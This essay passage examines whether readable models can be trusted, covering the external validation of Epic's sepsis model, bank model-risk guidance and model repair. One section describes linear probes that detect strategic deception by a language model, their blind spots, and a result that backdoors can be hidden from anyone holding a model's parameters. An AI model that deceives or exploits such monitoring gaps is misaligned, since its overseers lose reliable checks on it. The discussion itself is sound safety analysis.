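Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

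The two sides also measured different things, so a change of population does not fully explain the gap. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a research institute at the university. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from patients the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients, so to that extent this is another case of a model trained on the wrong target.

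A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), gives clearer evidence about the effect of patient populations. It compared two versions of Epic's model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis throughout. The original version has fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, yet its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. Some of this variation may come from differences in how the hospitals record data. But IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

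The case shows that a simple form does not ensure good performance. It is not evidence that inspection failed, because the coefficients were not public and outside doctors could not check them for faults.

Epic's second version is an ensemble of boosted trees, which is generally much harder to check exhaustively than a logistic regression. It did better than the original at all four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. This does not prove that trees are better suited to the task, because Epic also addressed problems with the first version's methods, and each site tuned the new model on its own past patients. Still, a hospital that kept the older model because its form was simpler would have missed more cases or raised more false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the older model.

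The newer model still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, while one of the other systems could set it at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis.

Large health systems can measure the AUC of boosted trees themselves because this requires only scores and outcomes, although a small hospital may lack the staff. The 2026 study suggests that an editorial quoted by Fierce Healthcare was too pessimistic when it warned that hospitals might be unable to validate models more complex than logistic regression for themselves.

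### Readable coefficients on unreadable features

A linear classifier can also take its inputs from inside a neural network. As the network processes a text, it computes intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results to detect something about the text or the network's answer. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They considered the method promising but not yet reliable enough to be a robust defence.

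Each layer of that model produces 8,192 activations for every word or part of a word. Anyone can list a probe's coefficients, but a reader who doesn't know what activation 4,017 represents learns little from its coefficient of 0.3, so the probe is not decomposable in Lipton's terms.

A network with two activations shows how this can hide a fault. Let d measure how deceptive an answer is and f how fictional it is, and suppose the network computes a₁ = d + f and a₂ = d − f. If the training examples contain no fiction, then f = 0, and the probes 2a₁ and a₁ + a₂ both equal 2d and work equally well. For an honest piece of fiction, with d = 0 and f = 1, the first probe gives 2 and the second gives 0, so with a threshold of 1 the first wrongly flags every such story. Someone who knew how the activations combine d and f could see this fault from the coefficients, but for a real network nobody has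 a complete account of what the activations represent.

The checks for linear classifiers still work on a probe, so a program can calculate exactly how far the activations must move before the probe's answer changes. But the requirement people care about is usually about texts, for example that the probe never labels a deceptive answer as honest. The probe's coefficients do not determine which activations a text produces, so a proof would have to cover the whole network, much as a proof about a tree that steers a machine has to cover the machine's motion. The proof would also need a precise definition of deception.

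Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer of some kinds of model can hide a fault that even someone with all the parameters has no practical way to find.

### What bank supervisors ask for beyond inspection

Banks have used simple scorecards for decades, and American supervisors have never treated reading the formula as a sufficient check. Their main guidance on models from 2011 was SR 11-7. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC, another of the three agencies, also used its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

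The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. The guidance doesn't mention scorecards by name, but a scorecard probably counts as a model if the bank chose its points by statistical analysis of past loans, even though adding up the points is simple arithmetic. A list of rules that loan officers wrote from experience probably doesn't count, even if it leads to the same decisions.

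The guidance divides validation into three parts, which would raise questions like these for a scorecard:

| Part | What the bank examines | Questions about a scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | design, assumptions, choice of data and the developer's own tests | Why these features? Which past loans did the developer use? |
| Outcomes analysis | how outputs compare with what later happened | Do people with 12 points default as often as predicted? |
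| Ongoing monitoring | whether performance holds up as clients, products and markets change | Do the predictions still hold for customers who apply online? |

Reading the scorecard helps with the first part, but it does not reveal which loans the developer left out. The other two parts need data on whether borrowers repaid. The bank can begin outcomes analysis by testing the scorecard on past loans before using it, but monitoring needs new data once the scorecard is in use. Suppose the bank lends to 1,000 people with a predicted default rate of 5%. It should expect about 50 defaults, give or take about 14 if the borrowers default independently. If 90 default, the prediction is almost certainly too low, although every proof about the scorecard's decisions still holds.

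Outcomes analysis can also miss mistakes, because a bank normally learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If a scorecard wrongly refuses a group of reliable applicants, the bank's loan records will not show the mistake.

Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a model's risk rises with its complexity, but also with the size of the portfolios and the importance of the decisions it affects. A ten-line scorecard that decides most of a bank's mortgages may therefore deserve closer examination than a complicated model with a minor use. The guidance recommends criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. It adds that a sound model can still be risky if people misuse it, and that substantial risk can remain after rigorous validation.

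Like hospitals using the sepsis model, banks that buy a model may not receive its code, data or method. Under the guidance, they should still learn how the model was designed and how well it performs, and monitor its results.

The guidance is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance.

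### Are readable models easier to repair?

Defenders of transparent models can accept all these limits and reply that a readable model makes faults easier to trace and repair. This is clearly right for some faults. Once doctors saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, they could correct it by changing one term.

The sepsis model might have offered a similar opportunity. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that its use of antibiotics as a predictor contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who saw a positive coefficient for antibiotic orders could have suspected that many alerts came after treatment had begun. With a linear score, a hospital could easily subtract the antibiotic points from the score behind each past alert and count how many alerts depended on them. For example, if a patient scores 7 points, 3 of them from an antibiotic order, and the alert threshold is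 6, removing the order lowers the score to 4 and there is no alert.

However, setting the coefficient to zero might not be a good repair. The other coefficients were fitted together with it, so removing it can make the remaining terms less accurate, as with the electrode that cancelled the noise in a brain signal. Retraining without the feature is usually safer, but a hospital that bought the model may not have the data to retrain it.

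Some population changes are simple to correct. If sepsis becomes more common but the features of patients with and without it stay the same, only the constant in the logistic regression needs to change. When the rate rises from 3% to 7%, the odds of sepsis rise by a factor of about 2.43, so the hospital adds the natural logarithm of 2.43, about 0.89, to every patient's score. This corrects the probabilities but doesn't change how the patients are ranked, so it cannot improve the AUC. The same correction works for any model that outputs probabilities, including a black box.

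Reducing the bias in the health-cost score did not require a readable model either. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the target to a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They needed health records to measure the bias and access to the training process to reduce it.
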